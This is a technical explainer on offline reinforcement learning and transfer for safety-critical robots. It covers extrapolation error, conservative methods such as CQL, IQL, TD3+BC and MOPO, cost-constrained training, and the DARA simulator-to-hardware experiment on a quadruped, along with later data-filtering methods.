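# Transfer learning in offline reinforcement learning for safety-critical robotics: what transfers and what breaks

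## Offline learning, transfer and safety limits

Reinforcement learning trains a controller with a numerical reward. Usually, the controller acts, receives a reward, adjusts, and repeats this many thousands of times. On a real robot, those trials wear out motors and can hurt people. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) instead uses a fixed set of recorded experience to learn a policy that earns high reward, with no new interaction during training. Transfer learning reuses something from one setting, such as simulator logs or a policy trained on an older machine, in a different setting. Combining the two in safety-critical robotics, where a wrong movement does damage, raises the separate questions of whether the robot still does its job in the new setting and whether it stays within its safety limits while doing so.

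### Learning from a log

*Knowledge Transfer for Cross-Domain Reinforcement Learning* (Serrano, Martinez-Carranza and Sucar, 2024) uses a food-serving robot as an example, which can also illustrate the basic terms. The state s is the robot's situation at one instant, including its position and speed, the tilt of its tray and the locations of the diners. An action a is one command to the wheels and the arm. The reward r is a number for each step, say 1 when a dish reaches the right table and 0 otherwise. The dynamics are the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action, so carrying soup has different dynamics from carrying bread. A policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state.

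Rewards arrive late, so most methods also learn value functions. V(s) is the total future reward to expect from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the same total when the robot first takes action a. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. The two functions obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out in full:

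Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of Q(s′, a′))

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy picks there. Training repeatedly moves the left side towards the right side, and each of these updates is called a backup. A network that estimates Q in this way is called a critic.

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to imitate the actions in a dataset and ignores rewards. If the dataset mixes runs by a careful operator with runs by a clumsy one, the cloned policy reproduces that mixture. Offline RL also uses the rewards, so it can combine the good first half of one run with the good second half of another. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine call this "stitching" in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021).

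Cloning has a second weakness, which remains even when every recorded action is perfect. If the clone errs with probability ε on states like those in the log, the best general upper bound on its total mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε, a result Levine and colleagues restate from earlier work on imitation. If an expert could label the states that the clone itself reaches, the bound would grow only as Hε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the two bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring a constant. They differ because one error takes the robot to a state that the log does not contain, where ε no longer applies, and further errors follow. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the deployed policy meets. Offline RL is also subject to it, because its policies reach unfamiliar states once they run, and it has an additional problem during training.

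### Extrapolation error

Suppose the serving robot approaches a corner. Every recorded run takes the corner slowly, and the slow turn is worth 1. A fast turn would be worth 0, because the dish would slide off and the delivery would end. But a neural network outputs a number for any input, even one missing from its training data, and for the fast turn it happens to output 5.

The algorithm next updates the value of the step before the corner. That step earns no reward, so its target is γ times the highest estimated value at the corner. With γ = 0.9, the target should be 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but the algorithm uses the false value of 5 and sets it to 4.5. The step before that gets 4.05, and the one before it gets 3.65. The error has spread to states where the data are good, and a policy that maximises Q will take the corner fast.

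Online learning would correct this error after one dropped dish. The robot would try the fast turn, the log would gain an entry with value 0, and training would lower the estimate of 5, bringing the target for the previous step back to 0.9. Offline, the log never gains that entry. The training loss compares predictions with outcomes only at recorded state-action pairs, so it doesn't correct the 5, and further training spreads the error to earlier steps.

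Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They point out that value estimates can end up too high even if the errors are not biased upwards on average, because taking a maximum selects the overestimates. Their experiments used a simulated one-legged hopping robot and DDPG, an algorithm that pairs a critic with a separate policy network. In one test, two learners trained side by side on the same data, but only one of them had chosen the actions that produced it. The other did markedly worse in every trial. In another test, the data came entirely from a trained expert. The learner soon drifted to actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Good data are therefore not enough without coverage, meaning how well the dataset includes the states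 and actions that the policy will need. An expert's log may cover very little besides the expert's own habits.

For safety estimates, the dangerous error is underestimation. A cost critic estimates the total future cost of an action. If it outputs 0 for a movement that is missing from the dataset and has a true cost of 5, a policy that seeks low cost will favour that movement.

### Four remedies

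Offline reinforcement learning can overestimate the value of actions that the data don't cover. Four methods from 2020 and 2021 each block this error at a different point, and later work on robots still builds on them. Conservative Q-learning and MOPO apply pessimism, which means lowering estimated reward, or raising estimated cost, where data are scarce. TD3+BC leaves the estimates alone and keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating unrecorded actions during training.

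Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changes the critic's training loss. To the usual squared Bellman error it adds

α × (average Q over actions the policy favours − average Q over recorded actions)

Minimising this term lowers the estimated values of actions that currently look attractive and raises those of recorded actions. At the corner, recorded outcomes keep the estimate for the slow turn near 1, but none support the estimate of 5, so it falls. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy as a whole is at or below its true value. This guarantee does not cover each action separately, so the values of some recorded actions may still be overestimated. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that the recorded behaviour gives every action some probability,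 which is not true of a narrow robot log. If α is too large, the policy avoids good actions that are rare in the data. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces this excessive pessimism by backing up values across several recorded steps at once, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the recorded behaviour. The paper reports consistent gains over single-step methods on D4RL, the field's standard collection of simulated datasets.

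Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, never asks the critic about an unrecorded action during training. The difficulty is then how to find the *best* action in a state without taking a maximum over all of them. IQL fits V(s) to the recorded Q-values with a lopsided squared loss. Let u = Q(s, a) − V(s). The loss is

|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u²

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 this is ordinary averaging. With a higher τ, an estimate that lies too low costs more than one that lies too high, so V settles near the upper end of the recorded values, at what statisticians call an expectile. Take a state where half the recorded actions are worth 0 and half are worth 1. The average is 0.5, but with τ = 0.7 the loss is smallest at V = 0.7, and with τ = 0.9 at V = 0.9. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), a recent method that builds on IQL,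 gives 0.7 as the typical setting.

A separate critic then learns Q(s, a) from the target r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared loss, which averages over chance outcomes. IQL applies the lopsided loss only to the choice of action. This matters for safety because a lopsided loss on whole outcomes would rate a reckless turn as good if it once kept the dish on the tray by luck. Finally, IQL extracts the policy by weighted cloning, in which each recorded action enters the imitation loss with weight exp(β(Q − V)). In the example above, with V = 0.7 and β = 3, the better action gets a weight of about 2.5 and the worse one about 0.12, a ratio of twenty to one. At β = 0 the weights are equal and the result is plain behaviour cloning.

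TD3+BC leaves the critic almost alone and ties down the policy. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an online algorithm with a policy network and two critics, and added a cloning term, so that the policy maximises

w × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. The weight w is 2.5 divided by the average absolute Q-value, which keeps the two terms in proportion whatever the scale of the rewards. Besides this they only rescale each state feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. That was enough to match the best methods of the time on D4RL, in 39 minutes of training where CQL took over four hours. The tie is soft, though. If the average absolute value at the corner is 1, the false advantage of the fast turn (5 against 1) counts for 10 in the objective, while straying from the recorded action costs at most 4 on an action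 scale from −1 to 1. The method works because it keeps the policy near the data while the critic is learning, so that large errors seldom enter the backups. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) uses a modified version, which adds noise to the recorded states during training, for turbines in a wind tunnel.

Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the average. Policies trained online varied little, but those from every offline method they tried, including their own, varied a great deal. They suspected that unfamiliar states were the cause and left the problem open. Benchmarks usually report the average, which can hide very poor runs and is therefore the wrong measure for judging whether a robot is safe to stand near.

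Model-based Offline Policy Optimization (MOPO), from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first learns the dynamics. Several networks train on the log, each of which predicts the next state and the spread of its own prediction. A policy then practises inside this learned model, with the reward

r(s, a) − k × u(s, a)

where u is the largest spread that any of the networks reports and k sets the strength of the penalty. If the model promises 5 for the fast turn with an uncertainty of 3, and k is 2, the policy receives −1. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised total never exceeds the true one, provided that u really bounds the model's error. They concede that the spread they use in practice carries no such guarantee.

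MOPO can depart from the recorded behaviour where its dynamics model has low uncertainty, so it is the most natural of the four methods for transfer to a new task. Yu and colleagues took the log of a simulated two-legged "cheetah" that had learned to run, changed the rewards to favour jumping, and trained on the result. MOPO scored about 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best run in the log under the new reward and 1,070 for the best method without a dynamics model. MOPO could do worse than model-free methods on logs with little variety of action. For one walking robot, it scored 18 while a model-free method scored 81. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted MOPO's uncertainty penalty for real robots.

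All four methods guard against errors from missing data, but not against harm that the data covers well. If a log contains many cases of a robot scalding diners, the model will be confident about the movements that cause scalds, and its value estimates for them will be accurate. Unless the reward penalizes the injury, caution about missing data will not steer the robot away from those movements.

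### Safety as a limit on cost

The usual way to charge for it is a second number. At each step the robot incurs a cost c(s, a), for instance 1 if it touches a person and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) then asks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c] ≤ d

where E is the average over all runs that the policy could produce, the sums go over the steps t of a run, and d is the safety limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this form to convenience: expected cost has the same structure as expected reward, so the same machinery can estimate both. Write V_r and V_c for the two expectations. The constrained problem becomes

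maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: V_r − λ(V_c − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes cost. Training raises λ when the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. With a limit of 10, a measured cost of 14 and a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.4. The resulting λ fits only the limit, reward and dynamics used in training. Offline, V_c comes from a cost critic with all the weaknesses described above, so methods that combine offline data with safety limits usually need pessimistic estimates of both reward and cost.

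A limit on an average permits individual violations. With d = 0.1 and no discounting, a policy complies if it hits one person in every ten runs, or if it hits no one in 99 runs and ten people in the hundredth. Discounting loosens the limit further. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts about 0.05 times as much as one at the start.

A tight limit on expected cost also limits the risk in a single run. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. With an undiscounted limit of 0.01, a run therefore has at least a 99% chance of containing no violation. A limit of 10 gives no such guarantee, because a probability can never exceed 1. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also note that a cost limit can imply a limit on collision probability but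 is not equivalent to one. They instead require the robot to remain in a safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Policies trained this way in simulation ran on a humanoid and a small drone without further training, although some assumptions of the theory did not hold in those experiments. Their algorithm also needs new runs of the current policy at every update, which a fixed log cannot provide.

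Stricter forms require the limit to hold in every run, or at every step. Which form fits depends on the harm. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below what the battery holds before the next charging station. A running total suits that case, but it is a poor measure for contact with a person, because nine safe runs do not make up for a tenth in which someone is hurt.

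### What is reused and what shifts

In transfer, the source is the setting that the data or policy comes from, and the target is the setting where the policy must work. Four things are commonly transferred.

Recorded data are the least tied to the source task. Engineers can rewrite the rewards for a new task, as Yu and colleagues did, and Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that learns to make an onion-and-carrot soup from the logs of two other soups. However, the recorded next states still reflect the source's dynamics. A transferred policy includes the decisions learned from the source, whether right or wrong. A critic's value estimates hold for one policy, one reward and one set of dynamics, so a change in any of these can make them wrong. A representation, typically the layers of a network that turn camera images into a short list of features, contains no decisions, but it may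 have discarded details that only the target needs.

Adding source data can also make performance worse than training on target data alone, which is called negative transfer. Serrano and colleagues list five standard measures of transfer: performance at the start of training, performance at the end, total reward, the ratio of that reward to the total from learning from scratch, and the time needed to reach a set level of performance. None of these counts safety violations, so a transfer can succeed on all five while the robot collides more often, unless the reward accounts for collisions.

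The possible failures depend on which part of the setting changes. The dynamics, body and safety-limit examples below come from Serrano and colleagues' robot, and the other examples extend it.

| What shifts | Example with the serving robot | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The new policy turns faster than any recorded run | The critic extrapolates, as at the corner |
| States and images | The restaurant dims its lights, or moves its tables | The policy meets inputs unlike its training data |
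| Dynamics | The tray holds soup, whose weight moves, in place of bread | The same action leads to a different next state |
| Body | A newer robot has other motors and sensors | Old commands and readings no longer match the machine |
| Task | The robot clears tables where it used to serve them | Old rewards and values point to the wrong goal |
| Safety limit | The plates are scorching, so the robot must put the diners' safety before speed | The policy and its price on cost still fit the looser limit |

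Transfer often changes several things at once. Moving from simulator to hardware changes the dynamics, and also the images if the robot steers by camera. Correcting recorded data for the change in dynamics, as engineers have done for a four-legged robot, does not address the change in images.

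## Simulated data reused on a real four-legged robot

*DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, mostly on logged simulator data. The training data included one or two million steps of simulated walking, depending on the test, and 30,000 steps recorded on the real robot. Simulated walking was the source and real walking was the target. The body, commands and task stayed the same, so the shift was in the dynamics, since a real foot slips and lags in ways that a simulated one does not.

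Collecting the real log still required running learned controllers on the hardware. Liu and colleagues first trained walking policies in the simulator, varying the robot's mass, motor strength, friction and control delay so that the policies would work on the real robot. The robot then walked over changing terrain under five policies to produce the 30,000 steps. The method therefore reduced the amount of real walking needed, but it still depended on having a controller that could already walk.

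The real log contained no rewards because the hardware did not provide the information needed to compute them, such as the robot's coordinates. Liu and colleagues therefore could not use its 30,000 steps to train or fine-tune a policy, and used them only to correct the rewards in the simulated log. They then trained a policy on the corrected log with a standard offline algorithm and deployed it on the robot.

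### Turning a difference in physics into a reward

The correction, dynamics-aware reward augmentation (DARA), replaces each simulated reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − η log[P_source(s′|s, a) / P_target(s′|s, a)]

where P_source and P_target are the dynamics of the two settings and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a certain push leads to a firm step with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.1 on the real floor. The ratio is 9 and its logarithm is about 2.2. With η = 0.1, the value in the paper's simulated tests, the firm step loses 0.22 of its reward. On the A1, η was 0.01 and the loss would be 0.022.

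To derive the term, treat success as a random event. Let a run τ with total reward R succeed with a probability proportional to exp(R/η), so that better runs succeed more often. The aim is to maximise the log-probability of success under the target's dynamics, which up to a constant is

log E_target[exp(R/η)]

Runs of the new policy on the target are not available. But an average over target runs can be rewritten as an average over source runs, if each run carries a weight for how much likelier it is in the target:

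log E_source[exp(R/η) × p_target(τ) / p_source(τ)]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so this is at least

E_source[R/η + log(p_target(τ) / p_source(τ))]

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action under the policy, and each next state under the dynamics. Only the dynamics differ between the two settings, so the other factors cancel in the ratio. The log of the ratio is then the sum over steps of log(P_target/P_source). Multiplying this sum by η gives the total of the corrected rewards.

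Earning more corrected reward in the source thus raises a lower bound on a policy's performance in the target, although its actual performance may be well above that bound. If a recorded transition is impossible in the target, the log-ratio is infinite, so the code clips it to between −10 and 10.

Nobody can write down P_source and P_target for a walking robot, and DARA estimates their ratio with two classifiers. The transition classifier sees s, a and s′ and outputs the probability that they came from the simulated log. The action classifier does the same from s and a alone. By Bayes' rule,

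log(P_source/P_target) = log[q(source|s, a, s′) / q(target|s, a, s′)] − log[q(source|s, a) / q(target|s, a)]

If the simulated log holds thirty times as many examples of the push as the real log, the action classifier should give odds of 30 to 1 in favour of the simulator. For a push that ended in a firm step, the transition classifier should give 30 × 9 = 270 to 1. The difference in log odds is log 270 − log 30 = 5.6 − 3.4 = 2.2, as before. The subtraction removes the effects of the logs' sizes and of the policies that produced them, so only the difference in physics remains.

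The sign of the correction depends on the outcome. If the push's only other outcome is a slip, slips have probability 0.1 in the simulator and 0.9 in reality, so a simulated slip gains 2.2η. Averaged over the simulated outcomes, the push still loses (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2η, or about 1.76η. This average loss is η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is never negative. An exact correction therefore makes an action less attractive on average whenever its outcome probabilities differ between simulator and reality, whether the real floor is more or less slippery than the simulated one.

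Liu and colleagues checked the mechanism on small simulated problems. One leg joint of an ant-like robot could turn to ±0.52 radians in the source but only to ±0.26 in the target, and the learned correction lowered the rewards of transitions beyond ±0.26. On a flat map with an obstacle only in the target, only the corrected policy adapted to the obstacle. When the obstacle was in the source instead, a policy trained only on the corrected source log never found the shorter path through the open space, because no recorded run had taken it. The policy found that path only when target data was added to the training. The A1 policies trained on simulated data alone, so they could learn to avoid simulated moves that fail on hardware, but not to make moves that only the hardware allows.

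Larger simulated tests showed how much target data the correction needs. One body part on the source robots had half the mass of the same part on the target, and training used a tenth of the standard D4RL log from the target plus a full-sized source log. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For a two-legged walker with CQL as the base algorithm, training on the full target log scored 111.0, and training on a tenth of it scored 49.5. Adding source data raised the latter score to 63.5, and correcting the source rewards raised it to 93.3. But with 5% of the target log, which is still 100,000 transitions, the score with corrected rewards fell to 0.1.

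One test on the hopping robot showed negative transfer, with source data lowering the score from 9.6 on the small target log alone to 1.4. DARA's correction raised it only to 3.7. Scores also varied with the correction strength η. In another hopper test, CQL scored 53.6 without correction, 99.7 at η = 0.1 and 60.5 at η = 0.2. Choosing η by trial takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot it would bring back the risky runs that offline learning is meant to avoid.

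### How far the robot walked

Liu and colleagues combined DARA with the base algorithms CQL, MOPO and BCQ on the A1. BCQ comes from the paper by Fujimoto and colleagues that named extrapolation error. It uses a generative network to propose actions like those in the log, then picks the one with the highest estimated value. The simulated logs differed in quality. A "medium" log came from a half-trained policy, and a "medium-replay" log held everything such a policy had experienced during training, including its early failures. Two more logs each combined one of these with expert walking.

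On flat ground, the correction made little difference. With BCQ and the medium-expert log, the average distance covered in a 300-step episode rose from 2.16 to 2.47 metres. The paper reports an average gain of 13.6% for BCQ across logs. With CQL, the distance went from 1.80 to 1.82 metres on the medium log and from 2.03 to 2.02 metres on the medium-expert log.

Several combinations of algorithm and log failed to produce a walking robot, with or without reward correction. BCQ failed on the medium-replay log. CQL failed on both that log and the medium-replay-expert log, from which BCQ had learned to walk 1.69 metres without correction. MOPO hardly learned to walk from any log, although its learned dynamics model had made it seem well suited to transfer. For these failures, the choice of algorithm and the quality of the log mattered more than the gap between the simulator and the real world.

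The gains were larger on a course with stairs and moving obstacles. For that course, the paper reports distances only for combinations that had walked on flat ground.

| Base algorithm | Simulated log | Uncorrected (m) | With DARA (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | medium | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| BCQ | medium-expert | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| BCQ | medium-replay-expert | 1.27 | 1.55 |
| CQL | medium | 0.92 | 1.40 |
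| CQL | medium-expert | 0.77 | 1.32 |

Pooling these distances gives gains of about 32% for BCQ and 61% for CQL, more than the 25.9% and 30.9% stated in the paper. All five comparisons show an improvement, which is fairly good evidence of better task performance on difficult ground, though only for one robot and one kind of task.

Distance is a poor measure of safety, however. A robot that covers 0.85 metres may have fallen, stopped in front of a stair or walked slowly, and these outcomes differ greatly in the damage they cause. Liu and colleagues do not report falls or collisions. The simulator's reward does penalise contact between the robot's body and the ground, but only lightly. Walking at the desired speed earns 0.1 per step, while scraping the ground with one part of the body when two feet are down loses 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01. A robot could therefore scrape along at the desired speed and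 keep 90% of its reward for speed.

### Selecting and repairing source data

Methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly address a slightly different problem, in which the target log is small but contains rewards, so the policy can train on both logs. These methods assume that both settings share the same state variables, commands and reward function. The robots' limbs may therefore differ in size, but the robots must have the same number of joints, described by the same readings.

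One family of methods discards source transitions that do not fit the target's physics. IGDF, a filter from 2024, trains a scoring network for this. The network is given a state and an action from the target log, the true next state, and several next states from the source log, and it learns to give the true one the highest score. IGDF then trains on the source transitions with high scores, which appear to obey the target's physics. A related filter, OTDF, scores source transitions with optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total distance.

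In *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a case in which filtering source data by dynamics alone fails. Half of the data came from a hopper with the same body as the target that moved at random, and half from an expert hopper with an enlarged head. When IGDF could keep a quarter of the data, it kept only random movements, which had the right physics but were otherwise of little use, and the resulting policy scored 39. The researchers' own method, DVDF, also kept some of the expert's movements, and its policy scored 67.

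DVDF ranks each source transition by

0.7 × (dynamics score) + 0.3 × (advantage)

and keeps the top half of each training batch. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual choice. DVDF learns it from the source log and rescales it to between 0 and 1. Take a random movement with a dynamics score of 0.9 and an advantage of 0.1, and an expert movement with 0.6 and 0.9. Their totals are 0.66 and 0.69, so the expert movement ranks higher. On a robot this has a drawback, because the advantage reflects the source's physics. A fast turn that the simulator forgives will have a high advantage there, and this can outweigh a poor dynamics score.

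*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) introduces LoDADA, which measures mismatch region by region. IGDF and OTDF measure it one transition at a time, and DARA trains a single pair of classifiers for the whole log. LoDADA sorts the target log into 30 or 50 clusters of similar next states and assigns each source transition to the nearest cluster, dropping those far from every cluster. Within each cluster, it trains a small classifier to tell the two logs apart from the state and action alone. If the simulated robot reaches a mid-stride posture with a gentle push and the real one needs a hard push, the classifier will be able to tell them apart, and LoDADA records a large mismatch for that region. It keeps 90% of the source data in well-matched clusters, 80% in moderately matched ones and 70% in poorly matched ones.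 A further term keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the target log, and the hopper did poorly without it. Differences in how the two recorded policies behaved could also register as mismatch, because LoDADA lacks the subtraction DARA uses to remove their effect.

*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (Yan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) corrects source transitions instead of filtering them out, because filtering wastes data. The method, STC, trains an inverse model on the target log to predict the action that connects a state to the next one. For example, if a command of 0.5 raised a simulated robot's body by two centimetres but the heavier target robot would need 0.7, STC keeps both states and changes the command to 0.7. It also adjusts the reward, using the slope of a learned reward model to estimate how the new command affects it.

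Correcting every transition in this way helped in some environments but greatly reduced performance in others, because an inverse model trained on little data makes inaccurate predictions. STC therefore adds a forward model, also trained on the target log, which predicts the next state from the state and action. It accepts a rewritten action only if the forward model's error falls below a set fraction of the error for the original action. With a fraction of one half, for example, an original error of 0.04 must fall below 0.02. Yan and colleagues report results that match or beat earlier methods. However, rejected transitions stay in the training data uncorrected, so their mismatched physics still affects the policy.

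### Judging data by its effect on values

Two transitions can look almost identical and still lead to very different returns. A hopper with a light upper body lifts its leg to 45 degrees and lands well, while one with a heavy upper body makes the same movement and falls two steps later. This is the example with which Liu and Long (2026), in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue against similarity as a criterion. Their method, TABB, compares the values that the transitions lead to. For each source transition it computes

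mismatch = |(r + γV(s′)) − (r̂ + γV(ŝ′))|

where s′ is the recorded next state, and r̂ and ŝ′ are the reward and next state that a predictor tuned on the target log expects. The value function V trains only on target data. Suppose the source transition ends in a state worth 10 while the predictor expects one worth 4. With γ = 0.9 and equal rewards, the mismatch is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Each transition's weight is proportional to exp(−mismatch), so a transition with a mismatch of 0.2 counts about 180 times as much.

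TABB uses the weighted source data only to train the critic. The policy learns from the target data alone, through IQL's weighted cloning. When Liu and Long had the policy imitate source actions as well, the score fell from 64.6 to 23.4 for a hopper with restricted joints and from 41.7 to 9.3 for a two-legged cheetah, while an ant-like robot's score stayed about level. In these tests, the source data was useful for estimating values but a poor guide to which movements to copy.

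They also replayed 10,000 source actions in the target simulator to measure the true errors. On the two tasks they examined, the error rose with TABB's mismatch, as it should. It did not rise consistently with the optimal-transport distance, and on one task it fell as that distance grew.

The table gives total scores from the papers' main tests. "Plain mixing" is IQL trained on both logs without correction. The rows cover different tasks, so totals are comparable only within a row.

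| Test | Target data | Plain mixing | DARA | Best earlier method | New method | New method, average per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVDF, 20 tasks with restricted joints | 10% of a standard log | 950.3 | 947.5 | 1001.6 (IGDF) | 1172.3 | 58.6 |
| LoDADA, 32 tasks with changed gravity or friction | 5,000 transitions | 894.8 | 886.8 | 1045.0 (DmC) | 1207.1 | 37.7 |
| TABB, 12 locomotion tasks | 5,000 transitions | 326.6 | 297.9 | 451.2 (MOBODY) | 584.2 | 48.7 |
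| TABB, 8 tasks with a robot hand | 5,000 transitions | 300.7 | 251.8 | 333.2 (MOBODY) | 453.4 | 56.7 |

DmC and MOBODY, both from 2025, generate extra training data. DmC uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and MOBODY uses a model of the target's dynamics learned from both logs. DVDF's total in the table is for DVDF combined with OTDF, which reached 986.5 on its own. DVDF combined with IGDF reached 1164.7.

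DARA does no better than plain mixing in any row. These comparisons come from later papers proposing competing methods, and three of the comparisons used far less target data than the 2022 paper's simulated tests. A classifier has little to learn from in 5,000 transitions, but DARA shows no gain with a tenth of the standard log either. DARA did show an improvement on the A1, but these results give little reason to expect one on another robot.

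LoDADA averages below 40 per task on a scale where an expert scores 100. Some of its results are close to random movement. With gravity at five times its normal strength, the two-legged walker scored 8.6 and the hopper 9.3. Xia and colleagues found that LoDADA stayed fairly stable when they removed up to half of the target data, and degraded more clearly when only 10–20% remained, which is 500 to 1,000 transitions. All the scores in the table come from simulation, where one simulator with altered settings stands in for the real world. Xia and colleagues leave real-world tests to future work. The hardware evidence for this line of methods is still the 2022 experiment on the A1, which tested the oldest of them.

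### When the physics changes again

Motors wear and joints loosen after the target log is recorded, so the physics at deployment may match neither the source log nor the target log. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, measured how such changes affect a policy trained with IGDF. They trained it on the full expert log of a simulated hopper and a million source transitions, then changed the hopper's joints. The score fell by 40.9% under a medium change and by 72.4% under a hard one. With only a tenth of the target log, the losses were larger at every level. An episode on this task ends when the hopper falls, so a large loss in score often means an earlier fall. These methods are meant for cases where the target log is small, which is where this fragility is most serious.

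Their remedy, DROCO, changes the backup for source data. Several networks learn the dynamics from the target log, and each predicts a next state for the recorded source action. The backup then uses the worst prediction:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ × (lowest value among the predicted next states)

If the predicted states are worth 8, 6 and 3, and γ is 0.9, the update uses the lowest value, giving 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. It does not use the next state recorded in the source data, which reflects different physics. Target data keep the ordinary backup. Using the lowest value everywhere can make estimates too pessimistic, so DROCO also adjusts the size of the value penalty and uses a training loss that limits the influence of extreme errors.

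The theory behind DROCO covers both problems, but it assumes that the set of possible next states includes everything the target's dynamics could produce and that values change smoothly from state to state. Under these assumptions, the learned values for source data never exceed the best that recorded behaviour could achieve in the target, and the policy performs at least as well as estimated when later changes in the physics stay below a certain size. A few networks trained on a small log cannot guarantee that the set includes every possible next state. Widening the set protects against larger changes but makes the policy more conservative.

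Qiao and colleagues report that DROCO withstands such changes better than earlier methods. In Liu and Long's locomotion tests, which involved no further change after training, DROCO scored 399.2, above plain mixing (326.6) and below MOBODY and TABB.

### The cost estimate keeps the simulator's physics

These methods all correct for how changed physics affects reward. Enforcing a safety limit also requires a cost estimate, and a cost critic trained on the source log learns the accident rate under the source's physics.

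In the earlier example, a push slips with probability 0.1 in the simulator and 0.9 on the real floor. Suppose each slip has a cost of 1, a run contains ten such pushes, and the safety limit is 2. An accurate cost critic trained on the simulated log predicts a cost of 10 × 0.1 = 1. The policy appears to be well within the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier falls towards zero and training stops penalising slips. On the real floor, the expected cost is 9, nine times the estimate. DARA lowers the reward for the push by 1.76η on average, which is about 0.018 at the strength used on the A1. If the push gains more reward than that, the policy will still use it.

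Filters based on reward can miss differences in cost. Suppose a landing is clean in simulation, but the same landing on the target robot knocks a knee against a stair without slowing the robot down. The reward and the value of the next state are nearly the same, so TABB computes almost no mismatch and gives the transition close to full weight. Neither TABB nor DVDF's advantage accounts for the cost of the knock. STC adjusts the reward when it rewrites an action, but a stronger command may also cause more strain or a harder impact, so a recorded cost would need its own adjustment.

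DARA, DVDF, STC, LoDADA, TABB and DROCO all define their problem with a single reward and no cost limit. Offline methods with cost limits come from a separate line of work. Liu and colleagues' table of related research lists one of them, constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ, 2021), among the methods that guard against unfamiliar states and actions but do not account for changed dynamics. A robot trained with simulated data under a safety limit needs protection against both changed dynamics and excessive cost. Running CPQ on a log with DARA's corrected rewards would not provide this, because the costs in that log would still follow the simulator's physics. Bounds on real-world cost exist for some simulator-trained policies, but they do not correct the logged costs.

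DARA's classifiers already estimate P_source/P_target, and the inverse of this ratio could be used to weight the recorded costs. In the example, each simulated slip would count nine times and each firm step one ninth, which gives the correct cost per push, 0.1 × 9 × 1 = 0.9. Such weights are noisy because the whole estimate then depends on a few rare slips, and if the simulated log contains no slips, weighting cannot correct the estimate. When Liu and colleagues used weights of this kind to correct for dynamics in their reward-based tests, the results were worse than DARA's on most tasks. DROCO's backup could also be reversed to use the highest predicted cost among the possible next states. None of the six papers tests either idea.

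The size of the target log would limit any such repair. If a violation occurs once in 10,000 steps on average, a log of 5,000 transitions has about a 60% chance of containing none, and the 30,000 real steps from the A1 would contain about three. Those steps had no reward labels, but some cost labels would have been easier to recover than the rewards. The robot's recorded state includes its roll and pitch, so engineers could have marked every dangerous tilt in the real log without knowing the robot's position.

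## One policy trained on data from sixteen robots

The methods for correcting simulated data assume robots with the same joints, so they cannot reuse a four-legged robot's log for a two-legged one. Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* and trained a single policy on logs from sixteen simulated robots: nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. This approach is called cross-embodiment offline RL, where "embodiment" means a robot's body.

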